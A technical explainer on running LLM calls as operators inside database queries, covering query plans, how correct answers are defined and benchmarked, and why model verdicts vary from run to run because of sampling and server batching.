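# LLM calls as operators in database queries: nondeterminism, error propagation, provenance and verification

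## How a database runs a query that contains LLM calls

A relational database stores data in tables and answers queries, usually written in SQL. For decades, a query could contain only conditions that a computer checks exactly, such as whether one number exceeds another or whether two product codes match. Several databases now also accept conditions in plain English. For example, an analyst can ask for the reviews that report a battery fire, and the database sends the text of each review to a large language model (LLM) and keeps the reviews for which the model answers yes. Researchers use the term semantic operator for a filter, projection, join, ranking or aggregation whose condition is written in natural language and evaluated by a model.

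LLM operators break assumptions that databases rely on. A conventional condition gives the same result for a row every time, so the database can freely reorder the steps of a query, and anyone can trace an answer back to the rows that produced it. An LLM can give two different results for the same text, and either may be wrong.

### Queries, plans and the optimizer

Take a retailer with two tables. Reviews has one row per product review, with the product, the text and a star rating. Orders has one row per order, with the product and the customer. To find every order of a product that some customer rated one star, an analyst writes:

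```sql
SELECT Orders.*
FROM Orders JOIN Reviews ON Orders.product = Reviews.product
WHERE Reviews.stars = 1
```

The join pairs each review with each order of the same product, the filter after WHERE keeps the pairs whose review has one star, and the first line returns the order's columns. The query leaves the sequence of these steps to the query plan, a tree of operators with the tables at the bottom, in which each operator passes its rows to the one above. This query has two obvious plans. The database can filter the reviews first and join only the remaining ones with the orders, which is called pushdown because the filter sits lower in the tree than the join. Or it can join all the reviews with the orders and then filter the joined rows, which is called pull-up.

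Both plans return the same rows. The pushdown plan checks for one star first and the pull-up plan checks for matching products first, but each returns a review and an order exactly when both conditions hold. In relational algebra, where σ is a filter and ⋈ a join, σ(R) ⋈ S = σ(R ⋈ S) whenever the filter reads only columns of R. The proof relies on the fact that "this review has one star" has the same truth value no matter when or how often the machine checks it.

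The optimizer is the part of a database that uses such rules. According to the *Planner/Optimizer* documentation for PostgreSQL, an open-source database, its optimizer plans single tables first and then joins. It considers reading each table in full or through an index, considers three algorithms for every join, and searches almost exhaustively through the possible join orders. For queries with very many joins, it uses a genetic heuristic instead. It attaches each WHERE condition to the most suitable step and chooses the plan with the lowest estimated cost. The search is safe because all the candidate plans "will produce the same set of results". An optimizer of this kind compares plans only by cost and cannot represent one plan giving a better answer than another.

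### The five semantic operators

The retailer's tables have no column that records whether a review describes a fire, so a query about fires needs a model to read the text. *Semantic Operators and Their Optimization* (Patel, Jha et al., 2025) formally defines such operators for the LOTUS system. Each operator takes a table T with n rows, an instruction ℓ in natural language and a model M, and M(t, ℓ) is the model's output on row t. A join instead takes two tables, R with m rows and S with n. LOTUS also specifies a reference algorithm for each operator, a particular way of calling the model that serves as the standard for faster methods.

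| Operator | Result | LLM calls when run naively |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | {t ∈ T : M(t, ℓ) = 1}, the rows that satisfy the instruction | n |
| Projection | {M(t, ℓ) : t ∈ T}, a new value for each row, such as a label or a translation | n |
| Join | {(r, s) : r ∈ R, s ∈ S, M((r, s), ℓ) = 1}, the pairs that satisfy the instruction | m × n |
| Ranking | ⟨t₁, …, tₖ⟩, the k best rows in order, where M places tᵢ above tⱼ whenever i < j | n(n − 1)/2 if the engine compares every pair |
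| Aggregation | M({t₁, …, tₙ}, ℓ), one text for the whole table | 1 if all rows fit in a prompt, otherwise about (n − 1)/(b − 1) with b items per prompt |

A join can take far more LLM calls than other operators because the naive algorithm gives the model every pair of rows. Matching 1,000 reviews against a catalogue of 500 products takes 500,000 calls. Joins are also common in customer queries. *Cortex AISQL* (Liskowski, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the engine behind the AI functions of Snowflake, a cloud data warehouse. It reports that nearly 40% of customer queries with AI operators from July to September 2025 involved several tables, and that these took over 58% of the execution time. The engine avoids the quadratic number of calls for some joins by turning them into labelling, where the model gets one left-hand row with the candidate values from the right-hand table and picks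 those that apply. On a dataset of CNN articles, this cut the running time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes. The model now answers "which of these match?" instead of "does this pair match?", so the two versions may return different pairs. In Snowflake's tests, the answers often improved.

To find the best k rows without comparing every pair, LOTUS picks a pivot row, has the model compare every other row with it, and repeats the process in the part of the table that must contain the cut-off. With random pivots and a small k, the expected number of calls grows roughly in proportion to the number of rows, n. A simpler design has the model score each row separately and then sorts the scores, which takes exactly n calls. Patel and colleagues found that this gave poorer rankings than pairwise comparison, but they ran most of their tests on Llama-3-70B, a model from 2024, and the gap may well differ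 for current models.

Aggregation can involve more text than a model can read at once. The engine usually handles this by summarising batches of rows, then summarising the summaries, until one text remains. With 100 items to a prompt, 10,000 reviews take 100 calls in the first round and one in the second. This method assumes that the grouping and order of the rows don't matter, which is true when a database adds up numbers but not always when an LLM combines text. Patel and colleagues note that the order of inputs within a prompt can affect quality on some tasks, and LOTUS lets programmers control how it partitions the rows.

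Because each operator takes tables as input and returns a table, an engine can mix semantic and ordinary operators in one plan. *Bridging LLMs and Database Systems* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a table of four conference attendees and a request for the most influential man from a technical company. An ordinary filter on gender leaves three rows. A semantic filter then judges the three companies and drops Procter & Gamble, and a semantic ranking puts Tim Cook of Apple above the other remaining man. If the engine had run the semantic filter first, it would have made an LLM call for a row that the gender filter could remove without one. One extra call hardly matters, but on a table of four million rows the order of the filters decides whether the query is affordable.

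### Five reviews and 150 orders

Kim (2026), in *When Plans Change Answers*, works through a small query of this kind in detail. This time the retailer is looking for buyers to warn, namely everyone who ordered a product whose battery caught fire according to at least one review:

```sql
SELECT Orders.*
FROM Orders JOIN Reviews ON Orders.product = Reviews.product
WHERE SEM(Reviews.text, 'reports a battery fire')
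```

Only the last line differs from the query about stars. SEM stands for a call to a model. In Kim's setting, this is a small, cheap decision model that returns a confidence p between 0 and 1 that the review satisfies the condition. Kim assumes that these confidences are calibrated, meaning that about 30% of reviews with p = 0.3 report a fire. The simplest policy accepts a review when p is at least 0.5. The fan-out f of a review also matters. It is the number of output rows the review produces through the join, which here is the number of orders for its product. Kim made up the five reviews for illustration and supposes that only r₁, r₂ and r₄ report a fire.

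| Review | Confidence p | Fan-out f | Verdict at p ≥ 0.5 | Truly reports a fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 0.98 | 2 | accept | yes |
| r₂ | 0.90 | 40 | accept | yes |
| r₃ | 0.60 | 5 | accept | no |
| r₄ | 0.30 | 100 | reject | yes |
| r₅ | 0.05 | 3 | reject | no |

The two plans from before are available again:

```text
Pushdown:  σ(Reviews) ⋈ Orders       5 model calls
Pull-up:   σ(Reviews ⋈ Orders)     150 model calls
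```

In the pushdown plan, the model reads each review once. The pull-up plan does the join first, which produces 2 + 40 + 5 + 100 + 3 = 150 rows, each with a copy of its review's text. The model then reads every row, so it reads the text of r₄ 100 times unless the engine stores the first verdict and reuses it.

Joining before filtering is sometimes cheaper than pushdown. If Reviews held a million rows and the retailer cared only about products ordered this morning, joining first might leave a few hundred rows for the LLM to judge. Snowflake's optimizer can move a semantic filter above a join in cases like this. In Kim's example, however, pushdown is cheaper by a factor of thirty.

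Recall and precision measure the quality of the result against the correct answer, which consists of the 2 + 40 + 100 = 142 orders behind r₁, r₂ and r₄. The policy accepts r₁, r₂ and r₃ and returns 47 orders, 42 of them correct. It misses the 100 orders behind r₄ because of one wrong verdict on that review. Recall is the share of correct rows that the query returns, here 42/142, or about 0.30. Precision is the share of returned rows that are correct, here 42/47, or about 0.89.

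These figures count rows with their duplicates. SQL keeps duplicates by default, a convention known as bag semantics, so if two reviews of the same product both pass the filter, each order of that product appears twice. Under set semantics, which a query gets by using the keyword DISTINCT, each distinct row appears once. The choice affects how much a wrong verdict changes the result. Suppose the retailer wants a list of customers, and a customer called Ann bought both the product of r₂ and the product of r₄. Wrongly rejecting r₄ removes one of Ann's two rows under bag semantics, but under set semantics she stays on the list because of r₂.

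The two plans return the same 47 orders as long as the model gives r₄ the same verdict on all hundred readings. The fixed threshold in Kim's example guarantees this if the model's confidence for a given text never varies, a condition the query about stars did not need.

### Where these operators run today

Researchers built the first engines with a full set of semantic operators. LOTUS extends pandas, the Python library for tabular data. Palimpzest is a declarative framework for transforming data with LLMs, and DocETL uses an LLM agent to rewrite and optimize the user's pipeline. The taxonomy of Zeng and colleagues lists semantic filters and joins for all three, and LOTUS as the only system with semantic ranking and grouping. *Beyond Quacking* (2025) introduced FlockMTL, now called Flock, which adds LLM functions to DuckDB, a database that runs inside another program. Its developers, a laboratory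 at Polytechnique Montréal, still label it experimental in DuckDB's extension catalogue.

Commercial data warehouses soon added LLM functions too. Snowflake calls its product Cortex AI Functions, though its engineers call it "Cortex AISQL" in their paper. According to Snowflake's release notes, four functions, including text classification, became generally available on 4 November 2025 (*Cortex AI Functions (General availability)*, 2025). The semantic filter and the aggregates followed on 22 January 2026 (*AI_FILTER for filtering with natural language predicates*, 2026; *AI_AGG and AI_SUMMARIZE_AGG*, 2026). In November 2025, He and Sethi (2025) announced a public preview of functions for filtering, classifying and scoring in Google's warehouse, BigQuery. The trade site IT Brief New Zealand later reported the preview of an aggregate.

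ClickHouse added a semantic filter to its analytics database in release 26.8. In September 2026 it still described its AI functions as a beta, and they were only in private preview in its cloud service. Databricks' function list for its SAP edition has a general function, `ai_query`, and functions for row-by-row tasks such as classification and extraction, but no dedicated semantic filter, join or aggregate. A user who wants a filter can have `ai_query` return true or false.

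| System | Filter | Join | Projection | Ranking | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | `sem_filter` | `sem_join` | `sem_map` | `sem_topk` | `sem_agg` |
| Flock (DuckDB) | `llm_filter` | none of its own | `llm_complete` | `llm_rerank` | `llm_reduce` |
| Snowflake | `AI_FILTER` | `AI_FILTER` in the join condition | `AI_COMPLETE`, `AI_CLASSIFY` | none of its own | `AI_AGG` |
| BigQuery | `AI.IF` | `AI.IF` in the join condition | `AI.GENERATE`, `AI.CLASSIFY` | `AI.SCORE` | `AI.AGG` |
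| Databricks | none of its own | none of its own | `ai_query`, `ai_classify` | none of its own | none of its own |
| ClickHouse | `aiFilter` | none of its own | `aiGenerate`, `aiClassify` | none of its own | none of its own |

Calls to a model can also fail outright, for instance when a query exceeds the quota of the service that hosts the model. According to Google Cloud's *Generative AI overview*, the function in BigQuery then returns NULL, SQL's marker for a missing value. A WHERE clause drops rows whose condition is NULL, so in a filter a failed call has the same effect as a "no". By default the query still succeeds, with a warning, however many rows failed. Users can set a limit on failed rows to make the query stop instead.

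Text-to-SQL, a better-known use of LLMs with databases, works differently. A person asks a question in English, the model writes a query, and the database then runs it with ordinary operators. If the model misunderstood the question, the mistake is in the SQL, where a reader can find it, and running the same query again on the same data gives the same answer. With a semantic operator, the SQL may be exactly what the analyst meant while the mistakes are among the model's thousands of separate verdicts on rows. Flock's ASK function combines the two by turning a question into SQL that itself contains LLM calls, so a wrong answer may come from the query, the verdicts, or both.

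## What counts as the correct answer

In the battery-fire example, the query's recall of 0.30 came from comparing its 47 orders with 142 correct ones. That comparison requires knowing which reviews report a fire, and a retailer who already knew that would not need a model. People who evaluate semantic operators use three standards of correctness. The oracle is the intended true verdict of the condition on every row, which usually nobody can observe. A reference judge is a strong model, or a fixed procedure for calling one, whose verdicts stand in for the oracle. Human labels are verdicts that people have already attached to the rows of a benchmark dataset.

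The choice of standard matters a great deal even for five reviews. Kim imagines a strong judge that gets four of them right but wrongly answers no for r₄. Suppose also that a human labeller counted r₃, which describes a battery that smoked and melted its case, as a fire. The last two rows of the table give the scores for the same 47 orders against each standard.

| Review | Fan-out | Cheap model | Oracle | Reference judge | Human label |
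|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| r₂ | 40 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| r₃ | 5 | yes | no | no | yes |
| r₄ | 100 | no | yes | no | yes |
| r₅ | 3 | no | no | no | no |
| Orders in the answer | | 47 | 142 | 42 | 147 |
| Recall of the 47 orders | | | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.32 |
| Precision of the 47 orders | | | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

Against the judge, the query looks complete. Against the oracle, it misses 100 orders of a product that caught fire.

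### A true verdict for every row

Kim defines correctness through the oracle and calls the definition oracle semantics. For the retailer's query it works like this:

1. Fix the true verdict on each review, 1 if it reports a fire and 0 if it does not. Here r₁, r₂ and r₄ get a 1.
2. Treat these verdicts as an ordinary column, and replace the call to the model with a comparison on that column.
3. Run the query as plain SQL. Whatever it returns is the correct answer.

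```sql
SELECT Orders.*
FROM Orders JOIN Reviews ON Orders.product = Reviews.product
WHERE Reviews.truly_reports_fire = 1
```

Kim writes the correct answer to a query Q on a database D as Q*(D). Here it is the 142 orders. Because the join runs as usual, any difference between Q*(D) and what an engine returns must come from the model's verdicts. The true verdict on a review depends only on its text, so the algebraic rules that let an optimizer reorder steps hold for Q*(D). The pushdown and pull-up plans therefore have the same correct answer, even when a model would make them return different ones.

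A plan's output should be compared with the oracle's answer rather than with the output of a plan people already trust, because small differences can add up. In Kim's example, one plan returns all 142 correct orders, a second drops 7 of them, and a third drops 7 more. Each plan differs from the one before by less than 5% of the correct answer, but the third has a recall of only 128/142, or 0.90. An optimizer that rewrites a plan in many small steps could lose any number of rows this way, even if each step changes the output only slightly.

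The oracle gives a promise such as "recall of at least 0.9" an exact meaning, but doesn't by itself provide a way to check it. Kim's definition covers filters, joins, classification and ranking. It leaves aggregation and negation for later work, so it doesn't yet define Q*(D) for a summary of the fire reviews, or for a list of products that no review connects with a fire. Kim's October 2026 paper tests the theory only in simulations on synthetic data, not on a real engine.

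### A strong model as the standard

Patel and colleagues define the correct result of a LOTUS operator as the one its reference algorithm produces with a strong model, whether or not that result is true. A faster method is a correct optimization if it costs less and meets an accuracy target with probability at least 1 − δ, where accuracy means agreement with the reference algorithm. In their experiments, the default target is 0.9 and δ is 0.2, so the faster method may miss the target in up to one run in five. LOTUS usually meets the target with a cascade, in which a cheaper model decides the easy rows and the strong model decides the rest.

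The paper calls the strong model the "oracle model", which can confuse readers because the model is an LLM and makes mistakes. In Kim's terms, it is a reference judge.

For some operators, the reference algorithm also determines the correct answer where the formal definition leaves it open. Semantic grouping is defined as finding the set of group labels that best fits the rows, a clustering problem that is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. The reference algorithm instead uses a heuristic in which the model proposes a label for each row, ordinary clustering merges similar labels, and the model then assigns each row to one of the merged groups. LOTUS treats the output of this procedure as the correct grouping, so another engine with a different heuristic could produce equally sensible groups and still score badly.

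In Patel and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, the two kinds of accuracy differed by almost nine percentage points. They used 1,000 claims from FEVER, a dataset of claims that people have labeled as supported or not by Wikipedia. The LOTUS program looked up evidence for each claim and then filtered the claims. They report that the program with the cascade was 99.8% accurate relative to the program without it. Measured against FEVER's human labels, the program was 91.0% accurate with the cascade and 91.2% without it.

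The 99.8% equals 91.0 divided by 91.2, so it appears to compare two scores rather than count the claims on which the programs agree. If the two programs had made their mistakes on entirely different claims, they would have agreed on only about 82% of all the claims. That extreme case is probably far from what happened, but the ratio alone doesn't rule it out.

The large practical advantage of a reference judge is that it works on any data. An engine can sample a customer's own rows, ask the strong model about them, and measure how often a cheaper method disagrees. This supports the claim that the customer loses little by taking the cheaper plan, but it doesn't count the strong model's own mistakes. Commercial and research engines tend to state their targets relative to a reference judge. Kim gives the example of JEVDB, an engine built around a small decision model, whose tolerance of 0.05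 for lost recall and precision is relative to an LLM judge and applies to each operator separately.

### From the judge to the oracle

Kim derives a bound that relates a guarantee against the judge's answer to accuracy against the true answer. Let O be the engine's output, with recall of at least ρ and precision of at least γ against the judge's answer. Let Δ be the set of reviews on which the judge and the oracle disagree. For each review i in Δ, let c*(i) be the number of rows in the true answer that depend on i, and let cᴶ(i) be the number of rows in the judge's answer that depend on i.

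```text
ε = ( Σ c*(i) + Σ cᴶ(i) ) / |Q*(D)|       summing over all i in Δ

recall against the oracle     ≥  ρ − ε
precision against the oracle  ≥  γ − Σ cᴶ(i) / |O|
```

The recall bound follows from counting rows. The judge's answer misses at most Σ c*(i) true rows, so it has at least |Q*(D)| − Σ c*(i) rows. The engine returns at least a fraction ρ of the judge's answer. At most Σ cᴶ(i) of the rows it shares with the judge are false, since a false row enters the judge's answer only through a review that the judge got wrong. The engine therefore returns at least ρ(|Q*(D)| − Σ c*(i)) − Σ cᴶ(i) true rows. Dividing by |Q*(D)| and using ρ ≤ 1 gives ρ − ε.

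In the example, Δ contains only r₄. The true answer has 100 rows that depend on r₄, and the judge's answer has none of them because the judge rejected r₄. So ε = 100/142, or 0.70. An engine with a recall of 0.95 against the judge is therefore guaranteed a recall of only 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25 against the oracle. This bound is realistic, since even an engine that copied the judge perfectly would return only 42 of the 142 orders, a recall of 0.30. Precision is unaffected here, because a judge whose only error is a wrong "no" never accepts a false row.

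The judge was wrong on one review in five, so its accuracy was 80%. If it had wrongly rejected r₁ instead, which has two orders, its accuracy would still be 80%, but ε would be 2/142 and the guarantee 0.94. We can therefore learn little about a query with a join from a judge's accuracy unless we weight each mistake by the rows it affects.

Rare conditions weaken the guarantee even without a join. In a single filter every disagreement counts once, so ε is the number of disagreements divided by the number of truly matching rows. Suppose the judge is wrong on 8.8% of rows, the error rate of the unoptimized LOTUS program on FEVER. If half of all rows satisfy the condition, ε is 0.176, and a recall of 0.9 against the judge guarantees about 0.72 against the oracle. If only one row in ten satisfies it, ε is 0.88 and the guarantee falls to 0.02. Battery fires are presumably much rarer than one review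 in ten. The real recall may be far higher than the bound, because the judge's mistakes may be mostly false alarms that the engine doesn't repeat, but the guarantee no longer rules out very low recall.

Estimating ε requires labeling some rows by hand. Kim recommends choosing them in proportion to the number of output rows that depend on each, and checking the judge separately on the rows that the cheap model escalates, because those rows are harder and the judge is likely to be less accurate on them than on average.

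### How engines score against human labels

*SemBench* (Lao, Zimmerer et al., 2025) follows the same procedure as oracle semantics but takes the true verdicts from existing datasets, mostly from Kaggle. For example, one query uses an LLM condition to count the positive reviews of a film. The correct count comes from running the same SQL with that condition replaced by a comparison on the dataset's sentiment label. The benchmark has 55 queries in five scenarios (film reviews, wildlife, online fashion, car damage, and questions over Wikipedia tables and images).

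UTN Data Systems' *Benchmarking Semantic Query Processing Systems* explains why it did not use a "gold standard" model. Such a model would have worked for any dataset or query, but a better model could invalidate all the earlier scores. In the battery-fire query, for example, if the retailer's vendor replaced the judge with one that reads r₄ correctly, the answer counted as correct would grow from 42 orders to 142, and the recall of the unchanged query would fall from 1.00 to 0.30.

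Lao and colleagues ran three research engines (LOTUS, Palimpzest and ThalamusDB) and Google's BigQuery, all using Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. They scored results from 0 to 1. For queries that return rows, they used F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision. Rankings and groupings had their own measures of agreement. For counts and sums, they used 1/(1 + relative error), which is lenient because a count twice as large as the truth still scores 0.5, and ten wrong acceptances can cancel ten wrong rejections.

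| Operator | LOTUS | Palimpzest | ThalamusDB | BigQuery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Join | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Projection | 0.81 | 0.76 | not supported | 0.82 |
| Ranking | 0.58 | 0.60 | not supported | 0.61 |
| Classification | 0.76 | 0.73 | not supported | 0.79 |

These results are from November 2025 and use a small, fast model. Newer models would probably do better, though Lao and colleagues found that turning on reasoning mode did not necessarily help. Scores also vary widely around the averages. On the car data, no query engine scored above 0.09 on one query that asks the model to judge recordings of car engines and brakes.

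The results in the filter row vary widely even though the model is the same throughout. Lao and colleagues attribute the differences between filters mostly to the prompts, since LOTUS and Palimpzest wrap the user's condition in detailed instructions and ThalamusDB uses terse ones. A reference judge also consists of a model and a prompt, so two vendors who both measured themselves against Gemini 2.5 Flash could be using quite different standards.

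Labels have faults too. On one filter query over film reviews, LOTUS, Palimpzest and BigQuery all scored 0.64, and ThalamusDB scored 0.74. The first three use different prompts, so the most likely explanation for their identical scores is that the model and the labellers classified some of the reviews differently. The score doesn't show which was right. Human labels also limit which queries a benchmark can include. The SemBench team covered as many operators as it could, but only with queries whose answers it could verify.

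*Large Language Model-Enhanced Relational Operators* (Su, Zeng et al., 2026) presents a second benchmark, which covers only relational tables. It has 290 queries that need one semantic operator and 60 that need several, over 27 databases. Three industry experts wrote the queries, each with a question, an executable plan and an answer table. The two who had not written a query checked it independently, and it stayed in the benchmark only if all three agreed. An engine's answer counts as correct only if it matches the whole answer table. In March 2026, Su and colleagues got the best result with their own system, which combined the best implementation they had found for each operator. It answered up to 86.67% of queries correctly, which corresponds to 52 of the 60 multi-operator queries.

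That score is high, but it was measured on small input tables. They average about 139 rows because the experts had to check answers cell by cell and wanted to finish each query within 20 minutes. At that pace, one person would need about 2,400 hours to check a table of a million rows. That is impractical for a retailer's own reviews, so in everyday use the choice is between a reference judge and a small labelled sample.

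### Conditions with more than one reading

All of this assumes that the condition has a correct answer for every row. Su and colleagues ensured this by requiring each question to have a single interpretation. If a reviewer found an ambiguity, the author had to rewrite the question or the plan, but users' questions don't go through such a review.

Review r₃ describes a battery that smoked and melted its case, and the labeller who called this a battery fire was not clearly wrong. A strict reading of "reports a battery fire" requires flames, and the correct answer then has 142 orders. On a looser reading, smoke and melting plastic are enough, and it has 147. Each reading has its own oracle, and Kim's definition works with either, but it assumes that somebody has chosen one. How much the choice changes the answer depends on which review is in doubt. If r₄ were the review about smoke, the two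 correct answers would have 42 and 142 orders, and an engine that followed the strict reading perfectly would have a recall of 0.30 on the loose one.

A reference judge doesn't remove the ambiguity, since the strong model picks an interpretation and the user may never learn which. A guarantee measured against the judge then means that the cheap plan mostly follows the same interpretation. This is useful if the judge interprets the condition consistently, which is less likely when the condition is ambiguous.

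Kumar, at the University at Buffalo, tested this on LOTUS in *Evaluating Variance and Reliability of LLM Powered Semantic Operators Under Ambiguous Queries*. Kumar merged the film database IMDb with data from the Join Order Benchmark, a standard set of relational queries about films, keeping only films whose title and release year matched in both. Kumar ran the benchmark's queries in SQL to get the reference answers, then scraped the corresponding IMDb web pages, kept only the relevant text, and ran LOTUS on it several times with ambiguous and unambiguous versions of the questions.

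Answers to the ambiguous questions varied more from run to run and agreed less with the SQL results. LOTUS's errors also leaned toward extra rows, and it seldom returned fewer rows than the SQL query. Kumar describes these differences qualitatively and does not name the models or give the number of runs, so the study supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

Part of the drop in accuracy also follows from the design. The SQL query encodes one reading of an ambiguous question, so a model that picks another reasonable reading counts as wrong. Kumar attributes the lower accuracy to such choices. The rise in variance is stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on which reading the query encodes.

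Lao and colleagues found a similar difference between narrow and broad conditions. All four query engines scored 0.99 or 1.00 on a query for complaints about engine problems, but between 0.69 and 0.90 on a query for crashes, accidents or collisions. The researchers guess that models do better when the problem is narrower and better defined. Rewriting the condition may therefore be the retailer's easiest improvement. For example, "reports flames, smoke or melting from the battery" makes the correct answer for r₃ clear before any model reads it.

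## Why the same call can return different answers

The pushdown and pull-up plans are sure to agree only if repeated readings of a review give the same verdict. The notation M(t, ℓ) suggests that they will, because it makes the output depend on the row and the instruction alone. The output of a real LLM call depends on more than that. Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Detent*, write it as a function which, slightly simplified, looks like this:

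```text
output = F(x, s ; M, D ; B)

x   the prompt
s   the random seed
M   the model
D   the deployment: serving software, type of GPU and so on
B   the batch: the other requests on the server at that moment
```

The seed s changes if the software draws a new one for each call, and the batch B changes from second to second. The provider may replace the model M or the hardware in D. The prompt x changes when an engine puts several rows into one prompt and the neighbouring rows differ. A call can also fail and return nothing.

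### Random sampling

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. The temperature setting controls how random this choice is. At temperature 1 the software uses the probabilities unchanged, and at temperature 0 it always picks the most likely token.

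In a filter, the verdict may depend on a single token, "yes" or "no". If the probability of "yes" is q, two independent runs disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), which is 4% for q = 0.98 and 42% for q = 0.30. If an engine sampled its verdicts on Kim's five reviews, using the confidences as probabilities, two runs of the query would accept the same set of reviews only about one time in five. Kim's policy avoids this by comparing p with a fixed threshold.

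An engine could also ask several times and take the most common answer. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) does this with ten runs per simulated survey respondent. Voting makes answers more consistent but not always more accurate. For example, the correct answer for r₄ is yes. If the model returns yes in 30% of calls, a majority vote over nine calls returns yes only about 10% of the time, at nine times the price.

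Temperature 0 would remove the randomness, but many current models no longer offer it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 family do not support the setting. Suzuki (2026), in *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models*, requested temperature 0 from 14 commercial deployments, each of which was one model accessed through one provider's service. Eight rejected the setting. Four Google deployments accepted it but, according to Google's documentation, ignore it. Only the two deployments of Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature 0.

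### Rounding errors and server load

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt often produces different texts. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces the cause step by step:

1. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of digits, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.
2. An LLM adds up long lists of numbers. The GPU programs that do this, called kernels, split the sums into pieces to keep the whole chip busy, and the way they split them depends on how many requests the server handles together.
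3. The server groups requests that arrive around the same time into a batch, so the batch size depends on how busy it is.
4. Other customers' traffic can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities for the retailer's review. If two tokens are almost tied, this can change which one comes first.
5. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single change can alter the rest of the text.

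Thinking Machines, an AI company, says that the usual GPU kernels give identical results whenever the batch is identical, and so rejects the popular explanation that answers vary because GPU cores finish in a random order. The company asked Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

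This noise is unlikely to change the answer in clear cases. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares several GPUs and batch sizes and finds a negligible effect on token probabilities near 0 or 1, but a significant one on those between 0.2 and 0.8. If the model answers in one word at temperature 0, the noise can change the answer only when "yes" and "no" are nearly tied. A model that reasons before it answers is more likely to be affected, since a near-tie between tokens anywhere in the reasoning can lead to a different conclusion.

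Xin and colleagues measured the effect of server load alone. They ran the 1,319 school maths problems in the GSM8K test set at temperature 0, with eight requests at a time, then 64, then all at once. The output text changed on 790 problems for Qwen3-30B and 484 for Llama-3.1-70B, and the final answer changed on 33 (2.5%) and 16 (1.2%), respectively. Overall accuracy moved by only about 0.3 percentage points, so nearly all of these answer changes would not show up in a benchmark score, but each could add or remove a row in a database query's result.

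### How often verdicts change in practice

Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested repeatability in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* because their method for tracing answers to sources reruns the model on parts of a text. They ran 500 question-text pairs from three datasets 50 times each at temperature 0 and measured the share of runs in the largest group of matching answers. When answers had to match character for character, this share was between 0.93 and 0.99, depending on the model and dataset. When an LLM judged whether answers meant the same thing, the share was between 0.97 and 0.998.

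Lin and colleagues conclude that outputs are deterministic more than 99% of the time once differences in wording are ignored, but their nine scores average 98.8%. The scores don't show how many questions were unstable. A score of 0.97 could mean that 6% of the questions split evenly between two answers, or that nearly every question had one or two odd runs. The LLM judge was right on only about 94% of pairs in their validation, so it may have missed or invented differences of this size. The models tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2 Flash, are now old.

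Suzuki's October 2026 test covers current models, with a task that resembles a semantic classification. Each prompt contained public documents about a blood glucose meter and one requirement, and the model had to answer "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", with a reason and quotations. Suzuki sent 70 prompts to each of the 14 deployments, five times on each of two days. Every deployment varied in some part of its output, and 12 changed at least one label. The table gives the number of prompts, out of 70, on which the five runs of the first day differed.

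| Model | Service | Label | Passages cited | Full output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | Azure OpenAI | 18 | 25 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 14 | 20 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 11 | 23 | 70 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 6 | 11 | 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 4 | 11 | 31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Amazon Bedrock | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini API | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Gemma 4 31B, deterministic mode | Suzuki's own server | 0 | 0 | 0 |

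Claude Opus 5.5 answered the same prompt "Satisfied" once, "Not satisfied" once and "Cannot determine" three times. When Suzuki reduced reasoning to the minimum in the eight deployments that allowed it, the number of unstable labels rose in seven of them, including from 14 to 42 for GPT-6 Luna through OpenAI.

These figures probably overstate the problem for short reviews, since the prompts ranged from about 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. However, Suzuki calculates that five identical runs only rule out a change rate above 45% per run for that prompt, so a zero in the table does not prove that a deployment is stable.

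Short answers from a fixed list can be much steadier. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had a Krippendorff's α (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance) of at least 0.97 over ten runs at temperature 0.2. GPT-5.4 mini reached only 0.60 on one of the two questions and 0.77 on the other.

Free-text output can vary much more. *Cross-Model Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) reports 120 calls per model at temperature 0, 20 for each scenario. GPT-4.1 produced 120 different texts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced 84 and Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 33. A semantic projection that writes sentences will therefore often produce a new string on each run, and a query that groups or joins on that column by exact equality may return a different result each time.

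### What deterministic inference costs

People who run an open model on their own hardware can remove the effect of the batch, usually with batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for a request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. Suzuki sent the 70 prompts to one server from eight senders at once. With batch-invariant kernels, all 350 outputs were identical to those from sequential runs. Without them, the output varied on 58 prompts and the label varied on five. The deterministic run took 18% longer.

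Other measurements of the slowdown are much higher. Thinking Machines' first version took 55 seconds for a job that normally takes 26, and an improved one took 42. *CoRun* (2026) reports that batch-invariant kernels reduce throughput by up to 74%, and proposes padding batches to a fixed shape instead. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a server with eleven requests, only one of which needed a repeatable answer. All eleven had to use the slow kernels, and throughput fell by 56%. It proposes running requests fast, then checking and correcting only those that need determinism.

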